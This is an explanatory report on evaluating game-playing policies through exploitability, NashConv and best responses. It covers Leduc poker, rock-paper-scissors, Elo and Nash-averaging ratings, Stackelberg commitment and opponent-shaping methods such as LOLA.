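# Exploitability and best-response training: evaluating a policy against opponents fitted to it

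## Best responses, exploitability and NashConv

Exploitability measures how much a strategy stands to lose against an opponent who knows it completely and plays to beat it. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Computer scientists adopted it to evaluate programs that play poker and similar games. Testers can evaluate such a program against fixed opponents, which they choose without regard to the program and keep the same for every program they test. They can also use a fitted opponent, which they compute, train or select in response to that particular program. Several methods for training game-playing programs search for a fitted opponent during training, so the same definitions apply to both evaluation and training.

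### Games, policies and hidden information

A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero however the game ends. Chess, Go, backgammon and two-player poker all qualify. Some programs score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so the payoffs add up to 1. Subtracting half a point from each player's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing how anyone should play. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used library of games and learning algorithms, uses the term constant-sum for any game whose payoffs always add up to the same number.

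A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can distinguish. A pure policy puts probability 1 on a single action in every situation, while a mixed policy leaves some choices to chance.

A small coin game shows why a player would do that. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. If both show heads, player 2 pays player 1 two units; if both show tails, player 2 pays one unit; if the coins differ, player 1 pays one unit. If player 1 always lays the same side, player 2 can win every round by always laying the opposite side.

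The coin game has hidden information because each player chooses without seeing the other's coin. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden. Much of the research on fitted opponents uses Leduc hold'em, also called Leduc poker, a small game that Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) constructed in *Bayes' Bluff* to keep the strategic elements of full poker at a manageable size. The deck holds two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one public card and a second round follows. A player may fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's stake) or raise (match it and add 2 chips in the first round or 4 in the second). Each round allows at most two raises, counting the opening bet. If nobody folds, a player whose private card pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher private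 card wins.

A Leduc player who holds a queen and sees the opponent raise cannot tell whether the opponent has a jack, the other queen or a king. The histories of play that differ only in that card form one information state (also "information set"). In chess, every information state contains a single history. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) counts 936 information states in Leduc. A policy assigns probabilities to a player's actions at each information state, because she cannot base her choice on information she does not have. The theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what she has seen or done. It then makes no difference whether a player randomises afresh at each decision or randomly picks a complete pure policy before the game starts.

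### The value of a game and Nash equilibrium

Let u₁(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Player 2's average payoff is u₂(π₁, π₂) = −u₁(π₁, π₂).

Suppose player 1 in the coin game must commit to a policy, which player 2 then learns. With a pure policy, player 1 can guarantee no more than −1. If player 2 instead commits first to a pure policy, the best she can do is hold player 1 to +1. Mixed policies remove the gap between these two values. If player 1 lays heads with probability 0.4, the average payoff is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 against heads and −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 against tails, so player 2's choice makes no difference. If player 2 also lays heads with probability 0.4, she holds player 1 to 0.2.

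The minimax theorem guarantees that the two figures meet in this way in every finite two-player zero-sum game, provided the players may mix:

max over π₁ of ( min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) ) = min over π₂ of ( max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂) ) = v

The number v is the value of the game to player 1, and −v is its value to player 2. The coin game is worth 0.2 a round to player 1, although it looks roughly even.

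A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching while the others keep theirs. In two-player zero-sum games, this is equivalent to the minimax solution, in which each player's policy secures at least the value of the game against any opponent (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*). Equilibrium policies in these games are also interchangeable. If a game has several equilibria, player 1's policy from one and player 2's policy from another also form an equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, relies on this property. A single policy can therefore be called optimal without specifying which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. With three or more players, every finite game still has an equilibrium, but playing an equilibrium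 policy no longer protects a player against whatever the others do.

An equilibrium policy never loses on average if the game's value is zero or the players alternate seats. Writers often omit these conditions when they summarize the guarantee. In the coin game, Player 2 loses an average of 0.2 a round even with perfect play.

### The formulas, and why the value drops out

A best response to a policy is a policy that earns its owner the most possible against it, while the policy itself stays unchanged:

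BR₁(π₂) = a policy π that maximises u₁(π, π₂)

and likewise BR₂(π₁) for player 2. There may be several best responses to the same policy, all with the same payoff. NashConv adds up what each player could gain by switching to one:

gain₁ = u₁(BR₁(π₂), π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)

gain₂ = u₂(π₁, BR₂(π₁)) − u₂(π₁, π₂)

NashConv(π₁, π₂) = gain₁ + gain₂

Neither gain can be negative, since a player can always keep its current policy. NashConv is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

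For one policy taken alone, the natural measure is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a single policy this way:

shortfall₁ = v − u₁(π₁, BR₂(π₁))

shortfall₂ = −v − u₂(BR₁(π₂), π₂)

The trouble is v. Finding the value of a large game is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy for it, and anyone who had the optimal policy would have less need to measure the others. But v enters the first line with a plus and the second with a minus, so it disappears from the sum:

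shortfall₁ + shortfall₂ = −u₁(π₁, BR₂(π₁)) − u₂(BR₁(π₂), π₂) = u₂(π₁, BR₂(π₁)) + u₁(BR₁(π₂), π₂)

The last expression is the two best responders' combined winnings. It equals NashConv because the terms u₁(π₁, π₂) and u₂(π₁, π₂) cancel in a zero-sum game, so computing NashConv requires only the two best responses. (The final sum in Timbers and colleagues' derivation is missing a minus sign, but it is correct if one reads the terms as the responders' winnings.) In a constant-sum game, NashConv is the responders' combined winnings minus the constant.

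If player 1 in the coin game lays heads half the time and player 2 lays heads with probability 0.6, player 1 averages 0.3. Player 1's best response to player 2 is always to lay heads, which raises that average to 0.8, a gain of 0.5. Player 2's best response to player 1 is always to lay tails, which lowers player 1's average to 0, a gain of 0.3 for player 2. NashConv is the sum of the two gains, 0.8. Measured against the game's value of 0.2, player 1's policy falls short by 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 and player 2's by −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, which also sum to 0.8. The split differs because a player's gain depends on how exploitable the opponent's policy is, while the shortfall measures the player's own policy. Working out how much of the 0.8 each policy is responsible for therefore requires the value of the game.

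### Conventions and units

Papers use "exploitability" for different multiples of the same quantity, and sometimes for a different quantity. *OpenSpiel* and Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players, while *Student of Games* and Caen and colleagues halve it in the two-player case. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) use the term for undivided NashConv in two-player games.

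Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, instead defines exploitability as the largest gain available to any single player. The coin-game policies above would score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 under these three definitions. Ganzfried's algorithm still minimises the sum of the gains, because the sum is smoother and easier to descend. In a small three-player poker game, minimising the sum ended with a largest gain of 0.0016, against 0.0236 when he minimised the largest gain directly.

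In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) ran into the problem when they tried to reproduce published results, and converted everything to one measure. This report also uses each term consistently from here on. NashConv means the undivided sum. Exploitability means half of NashConv for a pair of policies in a two-player zero-sum game, and the shortfall from the game's value for a single policy. When a program plays both seats in turn, as poker programs do, the value of a pair of games, one in each seat, is zero. Johanson and colleagues therefore interpret half of NashConv as the program's average loss per game to a worst-case opponent.

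In two-player Texas hold'em, before seeing any cards, one player must put a small blind in the pot and the other a big blind, which is twice as large. Stakes vary from table to table, so researchers express results in thousandths of a big blind per game, or milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g). *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, reports that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, the average of 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, and that, as a rule of thumb, a human professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g. Recent work such as *PokerSkill* (2026), on language models playing poker, calls the same unit mbb/hand. Poker players prefer big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), where 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/g.

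You can tell which convention a paper follows from the value it reports for a player who always folds. Timbers and colleagues list a NashConv of 1.50 big blinds per game for this policy, and *DeepStack* reports half that, 750 mbb/g (0.75 big blinds).

### Freezing one player

Every method for finding a fitted opponent holds player 2's policy fixed, which leaves player 1 with a single-agent problem. The probabilities in π₂ no longer change, so player 1 can treat a raise by player 2 as a chance event, like the turn of a card. Maximising a payoff in an environment with constant odds is a Markov decision process, and Lanctot and colleagues observe in their 2017 paper that any reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to it. Player 2's policy has to stay fixed because, if player 2 kept learning, the odds would shift while player 1 was still estimating them, and many algorithms would lose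 their guarantee of convergence.

A best responder knows the frozen policy but does not see the opponent's cards, though it can infer something about them from the opponent's actions. Suppose that a frozen Leduc policy always opens with a raise when it holds a king, does so a third of the time with a jack, and never does so with a queen. If the responder holds a queen, two kings and two jacks remain among the cards it cannot see, so after a raise the odds are three to one that the opponent has a king. Timbers and colleagues train a responder that searches ahead, and it samples the opponent's possible cards according to odds like these, never from the actual deal. A responder that saw the real cards could win more than a true best response can.

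For a small game, a computer can solve the responder's problem exactly by dynamic programming, working backwards from the ends of the game. Johanson and colleagues describe the conventional method as a recursive walk through the responder's information states. At each possible end of a hand, the program takes all the deals that the responder cannot tell apart, multiplies the payoff in each by the probability that chance and the frozen policy lead there, and adds up the products. Where chance or the frozen player acts, it adds the values of the branches without weighting them again, because the products already include those probabilities. Where the responder acts, it keeps the most valuable branch. The value computed at the start of the game is the best response's average payoff, and the branches the program kept make up the best response. Because the responder can take the best branch each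 time, there is always a pure best response, even to a mixed policy.

Computing NashConv takes one walk through the game for each seat. Each walk visits every state once, which is quick in Leduc but prohibitively slow in full-sized poker. Caen and colleagues used exact best responses to measure the exploitability of twelve deliberately distorted versions of an equilibrium policy for Leduc. The results ranged from 0.15 big blinds per hand for a mildly passive version to 1.26 for one that raised far too often.

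In larger games the responder has to learn, search, or do both. In reinforcement learning, a program plays the game many times and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher payoffs. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a table estimating the total reward each action in each state will eventually bring. After every move, it adjusts the estimate for that action towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the best action in the next state. In big games, a neural network replaces the table and generalizes to similar states. Tree search instead explores possible continuations from the current position when the program has to move. The minimax version assumes that each side picks its best reply, and it stops at some depth and uses an estimate of the position's value in place of the rest of the game. Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulated continuations and directs more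 of them towards moves that have turned out well so far. Learning and search are easily combined by training a network on past games to supply the estimates that the search needs. Neither is certain to find the best response, so the average winnings of an opponent produced this way are only a lower bound on what a true best response would win.

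## Fixed and fitted opponents in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out every fitted opponent by hand. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. The game is zero-sum and both players have the same options, so its value is 0. A policy for a single round consists of three probabilities, r for rock, p for paper and s for scissors. Its exploitability is the highest average score per round that any opponent can get against it.

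Suppose a fixed opponent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Always playing rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, always playing paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. No policy earns more than 0.1, so a tester with only this opponent would rank always-paper first. An opponent fitted to always-paper plays scissors and wins every round, which gives always-paper an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. The uniform policy, which plays each move a third of the time, earns 0 against every opponent, including this fixed one, so its exploitability is 0.

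Most policies fall between these two. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 points a round. Always playing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and always playing paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A mixed reply earns a weighted average of these three numbers, so it can't do better than 0.3. Paper is therefore the best response, and the policy's exploitability is 0.3. The table gives the same calculation for some other policies.

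| Policy (rock/paper/scissors, %) | Earns against the 40/30/30 opponent | Rock wins from it | Paper wins from it | Scissors wins from it | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100/0 | 0.10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50/50/0 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 30/50/20 | 0.03 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why mixing pays only against a fitted opponent

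Against the 40/30/30 opponent, a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s earns 0 × r + 0.1 × p − 0.1 × s on average. The multipliers are constant because the opponent never changes, so the payoff is linear in the policy. A mixed policy therefore earns the weighted average of what the pure policies earn. That average cannot exceed the payoff of the best pure policy, so some pure policy is always optimal. The same holds for a panel of fixed opponents who appear with fixed frequencies, and for longer games such as poker. Training that only maximises the average result against fixed opponents never needs to produce a policy that randomises.

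A best responder picks whichever reply hurts the policy most, so the policy earns

worst-case payoff = min( p − s, s − r, r − p )

where the three terms are its payoffs against rock, paper and scissors. Each term is linear, and the smallest of several linear functions is concave. This means that a mixture of two policies does at least as well in the worst case as the average of the two, and sometimes strictly better. Always-rock and always-paper each have a worst case of −1. A player who tosses a coin between them has a worst case of −0.5, because paper, the best reply, now ties half the time.

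The opponent that determines the exploitability score also changes with the policy. If a 50/30/20 policy gradually shifts weight from rock to paper, leaving scissors at 20%, paper is the best reply at first, and its winnings fall as the share of rock shrinks. At about 33/47/20, paper and scissors both win 0.13. After that, scissors is the best reply and exploitability rises again, reaching 0.2 at 30/50/20. Against the fixed 40/30/30 opponent, every percentage point moved from rock to paper adds 0.001 to the policy's average payoff throughout the shift.

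Because rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, the reply with the highest payoff for the opponent also gives the policy its lowest payoff. This may not hold when the opponent has other goals.

### What a panel of fixed opponents misses

A tester can try to approximate a best responder with a panel of fixed opponents, recording the most that any of them wins against the policy. This result is a lower bound on exploitability, because exploitability is the maximum over all opponents and the panel includes only some.

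Training against the panel can make the bound worse. Suppose the panel consists of always-rock and always-paper. Tested on the 50/30/20 policy, it finds the full 0.3, because paper is the best response. Training the policy to maximise its average result against the two produces always-paper, which beats always-rock and ties with always-paper. The panel now wins nothing, while the true exploitability has risen to 1. Training the policy to maximise its worst result within the panel is more cautious, but it produces a policy of two-thirds paper and one-third scissors. This policy beats both panel members by a third of a point a round but loses two-thirds of a point a round to always-scissors, which is not in the panel.

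*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) compares how much a bot loses to a fixed panel of opponents with how much it loses to opponents trained against it. The panel is 43 bots from two programming contests held around 2000. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and a bot can base its moves on all earlier rounds. The panel member that did best against each bot won 316.1 points a match from it, averaged over the 43 bots. The researchers then trained eight learners against each bot, using two reinforcement learning methods and four memory lengths, and kept the best result. These results averaged 420.3 points a match, which is a lower bound on what a best response could win. The panel's average was about 75% of that.

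One agent in the same experiments had a much larger gap. It used the language model Chinchilla to predict the opponent's most likely next move from the match history, and always played the move that beats it. The most successful bot won 45.8 points a match from this agent, but because the agent never randomises, an opponent with its own copy of the model could work out each move in advance and win all 1,000 rounds.

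Measured exploitability can also be too high. The uniform policy, whose exploitability is 0, measured 9.31 points a match. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to taking the maximum of noisy estimates and to the way computers generate random numbers. Darse Billings, who ran the two contests, described an extreme case of the second problem in a discussion thread (Billings (1999), *RoShamBo Programming Competition*). A program called Nostradamus reverse-engineered the random number generator and scored 100% against the supposedly uniform player, which was therefore as exploitable as always-rock. Billings kept Nostradamus out of the official event.

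Adding an equilibrium policy to the panel may not help much, because it isn't designed to exploit other players' mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy draws with everyone on average, so every policy gets the same average score against it. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium policy against one trained by reinforcement learning, and the near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 chips a game. A best responder would have won about 2.4, half the learned policy's NashConv of 4.78.

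### Cycles and Elo ratings

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. This relation is non-transitive, which is a problem for any system that rates each player with a single number. The best-known such system is Elo, which comes from chess. Under Elo, a player rated d points above the opponent is expected to win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and the transfer is larger if the result was unexpected. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that testers widely use Elo, including on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by comparing their responses to users' prompts.

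Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that if one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, all three will receive the same Elo rating. The ratings then predict an even chance in every match between them, although the winner of each is certain.

In their next example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 99% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, the three agents have equal Elo ratings. Adding a copy of paper gives scissors another opponent it nearly always beats, and rock another it nearly always loses to. Although the original agents play as before, fitting Elo ratings to the new results puts scissors about 90 points above the two papers and rock about 90 points below them. These ratings imply that scissors has a 74% chance of beating rock, when it actually loses 99% of their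 matches.

Changing the match schedule can shift the ratings even if the pool stays the same. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that Elo settles on a unique set of final ratings for any fixed schedule that connects all the players. But unless the win probabilities fit the Elo formula exactly, different schedules lead to different ratings. If the ring above has only rock–scissors and scissors–paper matches, rock finishes about 800 points above scissors, and scissors about 800 above paper. Replacing the rock–scissors matches with paper–rock matches moves rock to the bottom.

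Results can violate the Elo formula even without a cycle. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 90% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, the players still have a clear order, but no set of Elo ratings reproduces all three results. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that this is usual in real-world games.

Still, cycles occur outside toy examples. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo and its rival Zen. A version with only a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with only a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat Zen in every game, yet Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three match-ups. An extended Elo that adds two numbers per player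 to represent cycles was right in all three, though *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that copies of agents can distort the extended ratings too.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most cycles in human chess on Lichess at middling ratings, and fewer among both weak and strong players. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes many real games as shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of cycles as the width. Such studies cover only the players in the data. Even if cycles are rare among strong players, an opponent trained to beat one of them could still succeed.

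Dependence on the pool becomes more serious when developers train for the rating. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated a leaderboard on which each new model improves in whatever way raises its Elo rating most. Across 32 runs, the models specialised in the skills that were over-represented among the prompts and neglected the others. The payoff is again linear, so with a fixed mix of prompts the steepest gain always lies in the most common skill. The simulated models are only lists of skill levels, so the result shows the incentive but not how far real developers follow it.

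### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, a rating method whose results don't change when copies of an agent are added. They first convert each win probability q into log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 0 for an even match and 4.6 for a 99% favourite. They treat the resulting table as a meta-game in which two players each pick an agent and receive its log-odds of beating the other player's agent. The Nash equilibrium of this game is a mix of agents that no other mix beats on average. If there are several equilibria, they use the most evenly spread one. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against this mix.

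With the original ring, the equilibrium gives each agent a third of the weight, and all three have a rating of 0. Adding a second copy of paper changes the weights to 1/3 for rock, 1/3 for scissors and 1/6 for each paper. Every rating stays at 0, but a plain average of the log-odds moves to −1.15 for rock and 1.15 for scissors. If the pool contains no cycles and the results fit the Elo formula, all the weight goes to the top-rated agent, so Nash averaging measures how each agent does against that one.

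The same method works with tasks in place of opponents. One player picks an agent, and the other picks a task on which that agent will do badly. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores for 20 agents, including human players, on 54 Atari video games. The human score tied for first place, so they suggested that the superhuman averages reported at the time were partly due to the choice of games.

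Nash averaging corrects for redundancy in the pool, but it cannot account for opponents missing from the pool. In a pool of only rock and paper, all the weight goes to paper, which gets the top rating of 0 even though scissors would always beat it. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that the method is only as good as its data and that small changes in results can change the equilibrium abruptly. In one of their examples, when a match-up between two agents shifts from just below even to just above, a third agent's rating falls from 0 to about −1.5, equivalent to an 18% chance of winning. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* adds that the equilibrium may base ratings on just a few tasks, however many are available, and that testers cannot give important tasks more weight.

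The original method also works only for two-player zero-sum games, because other games may have many equilibria that lead to different ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same resistance to copies in games with any number of players and any payoffs. It uses a looser kind of equilibrium, in which players may coordinate their choices, and rates each agent by what a player would gain or lose by switching to it. One motivation for the paper is Chatbot Arena, where anyone could inflate a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that suit it.

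### Where fixed opponents are the better test

Someone who expects to face the 40/30/30 player repeatedly should play paper and gain about 100 points every 1,000 rounds. The uniform policy gives up those points to guard against an opponent who may never appear. Researchers have measured this trade-off in poker.

Billings barred the uniform player from his contest and told entrants it was not worth submitting anyway, because it could not exploit weak programs and was sure to finish in the middle. He distinguished optimal play, which cannot lose on average, from maximal play, which takes risks to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of RPS Contest, a later open contest, random play wins about half its matches, while the leading programs win 80% to 90%. In the 43-bot panel, the uniform policy averages 0 points a match, and the best bot, Greenberg, averages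 288.

Exploitability can also be too coarse to separate good players from bad ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best responder beats both every time, so they are equally exploitable, even though the difference between them would be obvious to ordinary opponents.

An agent's average score against a fixed set of opponents predicts its future results only while that set stays the same. Lanctot and colleagues trained an agent against all 43 bots, and it averaged about 220 points a match. When they trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, across 50 different splits, it averaged 120 to 130 points, which was still a comfortable win but little more than half the earlier margin.

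## A commitment game in which the fitted opponent is not an adversary

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's best reply is also the one that harms the other player most. In a general-sum game, where the payoffs need not add up to a constant, the opponent's best reply maximizes its own payoff regardless of what the other player earns, and may even benefit the other player.

Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006) in which the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

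| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player earns one point more from Up than from Down, whatever the column player does. If both choose at the same time, the row player should therefore play Up. The column player's best reply is Left, and each player earns 1. Up and Left is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

### Committing before the opponent chooses

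Suppose the row player instead announces a policy and cannot go back on it. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) describes this as a Stackelberg or leadership game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and one or more followers observe it before they act.

Let q be the probability that the row player plays Down. The column player earns 1 − q from Left and q from Right, so she plays Left if q is below one half and Right if it is above. At one half she is indifferent, and the usual convention breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The row player earns 1 − q against Left and 3 − q against Right.

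| q | Column player's best reply | Row player earns | Row player earns against an adversary | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Left | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Right | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Right | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Right | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The best commitment is q = 0.5, which earns 2.5. This result doesn't depend much on the tie-breaking rule, since q = 0.51 makes Right strictly better for the column player and still earns 2.49. A program can find the best commitment in any small game by finding, for each of the follower's replies, the leader policy that earns the most while keeping that reply optimal, and then picking the best of these policies. Here the best policy that keeps Left optimal earns 1, and the best one that keeps Right optimal earns 2.5.

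A learner that treats its opponent as fixed never finds this policy. Raising q lowers its payoff at the same rate against either column, so it keeps lowering q. If it starts at q = 0.8, its payoff rises from 2.2 to 2.5 as q falls to 0.5. Then the column player switches to Left, and the payoff drops to about 0.5. Lowering q still helps against Left, so the learner continues to q = 0, where its payoff is 1.

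An adversary, who only wants the row player to do badly, always plays Left. This leaves the row player with 1 − q, so the policy with the best worst case is again q = 0. The value of playing Down shows up only in tests against an opponent who pursues her own payoff.

NashConv also gives the worse outcome a better score. At q = 0.5 with the column player on Right, the row player could switch to Up and earn 3, a gain of 0.5. The column player earns 0.5 from either reply, so she gains nothing by switching. NashConv is therefore 0.5, compared with 0 for the equilibrium in which the row player earns 1. The calculation keeps the column player on Right, although she would move back to Left if she learned of the row player's switch.

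This omission does no harm in a zero-sum game because, by the minimax theorem, announcing the right mixed policy first neither helps nor hurts. In a general-sum game, a leader can always announce her part of a Nash equilibrium, so under the usual tie-breaking rule she never does worse than in her best equilibrium. She may do much better, and the follower sometimes does worse. For example, the column player earns 1 in the equilibrium but only 0.5 when the row player commits to q = 0.5.

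### The missing term in the gradient

Many learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the payoff rises fastest. Let p be a number that describes player 1's policy, and let b(p) describe player 2's response to it. If b changes smoothly, a small change in p affects player 1's payoff u₁ directly and also through the response. By the chain rule,

d/dp u₁(p, b(p)) = ∂u₁/∂p + ∂u₁/∂b × b′(p)

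The first term is the slope with the opponent held fixed, and an ordinary learner follows only this term. The second term multiplies the value to player 1 of a change in the response by the rate at which the response changes.

In a zero-sum game, a best responder picks the b that minimizes u₁. If that b lies strictly between its limits, the slope ∂u₁/∂b must be zero, or a slightly different b would make u₁ smaller. If b sits at a limit, as a pure policy does, a small change in p usually doesn't move it, so b′(p) is zero. In both cases the second term is zero, a result economists call the envelope theorem. The exceptions are points where two replies tie and the slope itself jumps, such as the 33/47/20 policy in rock-paper-scissors.

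A training method for zero-sum games can therefore fit a best response, freeze it, improve the policy against it for a short step, and then fit a new one. It must keep refitting the opponent, but it can ignore how the best response would have changed during the step. If the fitted opponent is only approximately a best response, the cancellation is approximate too.

In a general-sum game, player 2 maximises her own payoff u₂. Her choice makes ∂u₂/∂b zero, which implies nothing about ∂u₁/∂b. The commitment game shows how much the missing term can matter. Suppose the column player plays Right with probability

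b(q) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(2q − 1)))

so that she mostly picks the better reply and errs more often when the two are close. She plays Right half the time at q = 0.5 and 88% of the time at q = 0.6. The row player's payoff is 1 − q + 2b, and its full derivative is −1 + 2b′(q). An ordinary learner sees only the −1. At q = 0.5 the second term adds 10, so the true slope is +9. Following it leads to q ≈ 0.68, where the row player earns about 2.27.

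Even a learner that keeps the term needs a good starting point. Below q ≈ 0.32, the column player hardly reacts to small changes, so the full slope is also negative and the learner moves down to q = 0. An exact best responder is even harder to learn against by gradient, because her reply jumps at one half and is constant everywhere else, so the gradient contains no information about the jump.

### Learning methods that keep the term

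In Stackelberg learning, the leader follows the full gradient and the follower adapts to each new policy. If the follower's best response lies strictly between its limits, the leader can compute b′(p) from the condition ∂u₂/∂b = 0. As p changes, b has to move just enough to keep that slope at zero, which gives

b′(p) = − (∂²u₂/∂p∂b) / (∂²u₂/∂b²)

This requires knowing the follower's payoffs and waiting for her to settle on a best response. Opponent shaping drops the second requirement and works on an opponent who is still learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, one that takes an ordinary gradient step and treats everyone else as fixed. The agent then maximises the payoff it expects after that step. In the notation above, it moves p in proportion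 to

∂u₁/∂p + η × ∂u₁/∂b × ∂²u₂/∂p∂b

where η is the assumed size of the opponent's step. The last factor measures how a change in p alters the direction in which the opponent learns.

In the commitment game, with q and b as the learning parameters, the expression equals −1 + 4η. An agent that assumes a step size η above 0.25 therefore raises q and draws the column player towards Right. An agent that assumes a smaller step lowers q to 0, as a naive learner does. The correction also does not account for the fact that the column player cannot play Right more than 100% of the time, so in this simple form the agent that raises q continues past one half to q = 1 and earns 2.

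Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player cooperates or defects. Each loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Naive learners ended in mutual defection, averaging about −2 points a round. Two LOLA agents learned to play roughly tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and so they cooperated. In iterated matching pennies, a zero-sum game, LOLA agents converged to the Nash equilibrium.

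LOLA assumes a naive opponent, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt. LOLA can also move away from points where ordinary learners would stably settle. COLA looks for a pair of update rules that correctly anticipate each other. Another variant, Stable Opponent Shaping, blends LOLA with a more stable look-ahead method and, according to *LOQA* (2024), has strong convergence guarantees.

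A second family of methods learns to shape opponents by trial and error. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts LOLA, which looks only one step ahead, with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and searches for behaviour that does well over all of it. The Good Shepherd is the closest of these methods to a Stackelberg commitment. It trains a policy that stays fixed while it steers opponents that are still learning.

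Researchers have recently tried to shape opponents with less information about them. Duque and colleagues proved in 2025 that one form of shaping amounts to changing the advantage, the estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual play. In the formula given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the agent adds a bonus to its advantage equal to its accumulated past advantages multiplied by the other player's current advantage. The agent therefore favours actions that help the other player if its own past play has gone well, and actions that hurt the other player if its past play has gone badly.

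Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models without a shaping rule, against a varied set of other players. The models, which base each action on the history so far, learned to work out a best response within a single episode. This made them vulnerable to extortion by players who exploit such adaptation. When each side tried to extort the other, they learned to cooperate.

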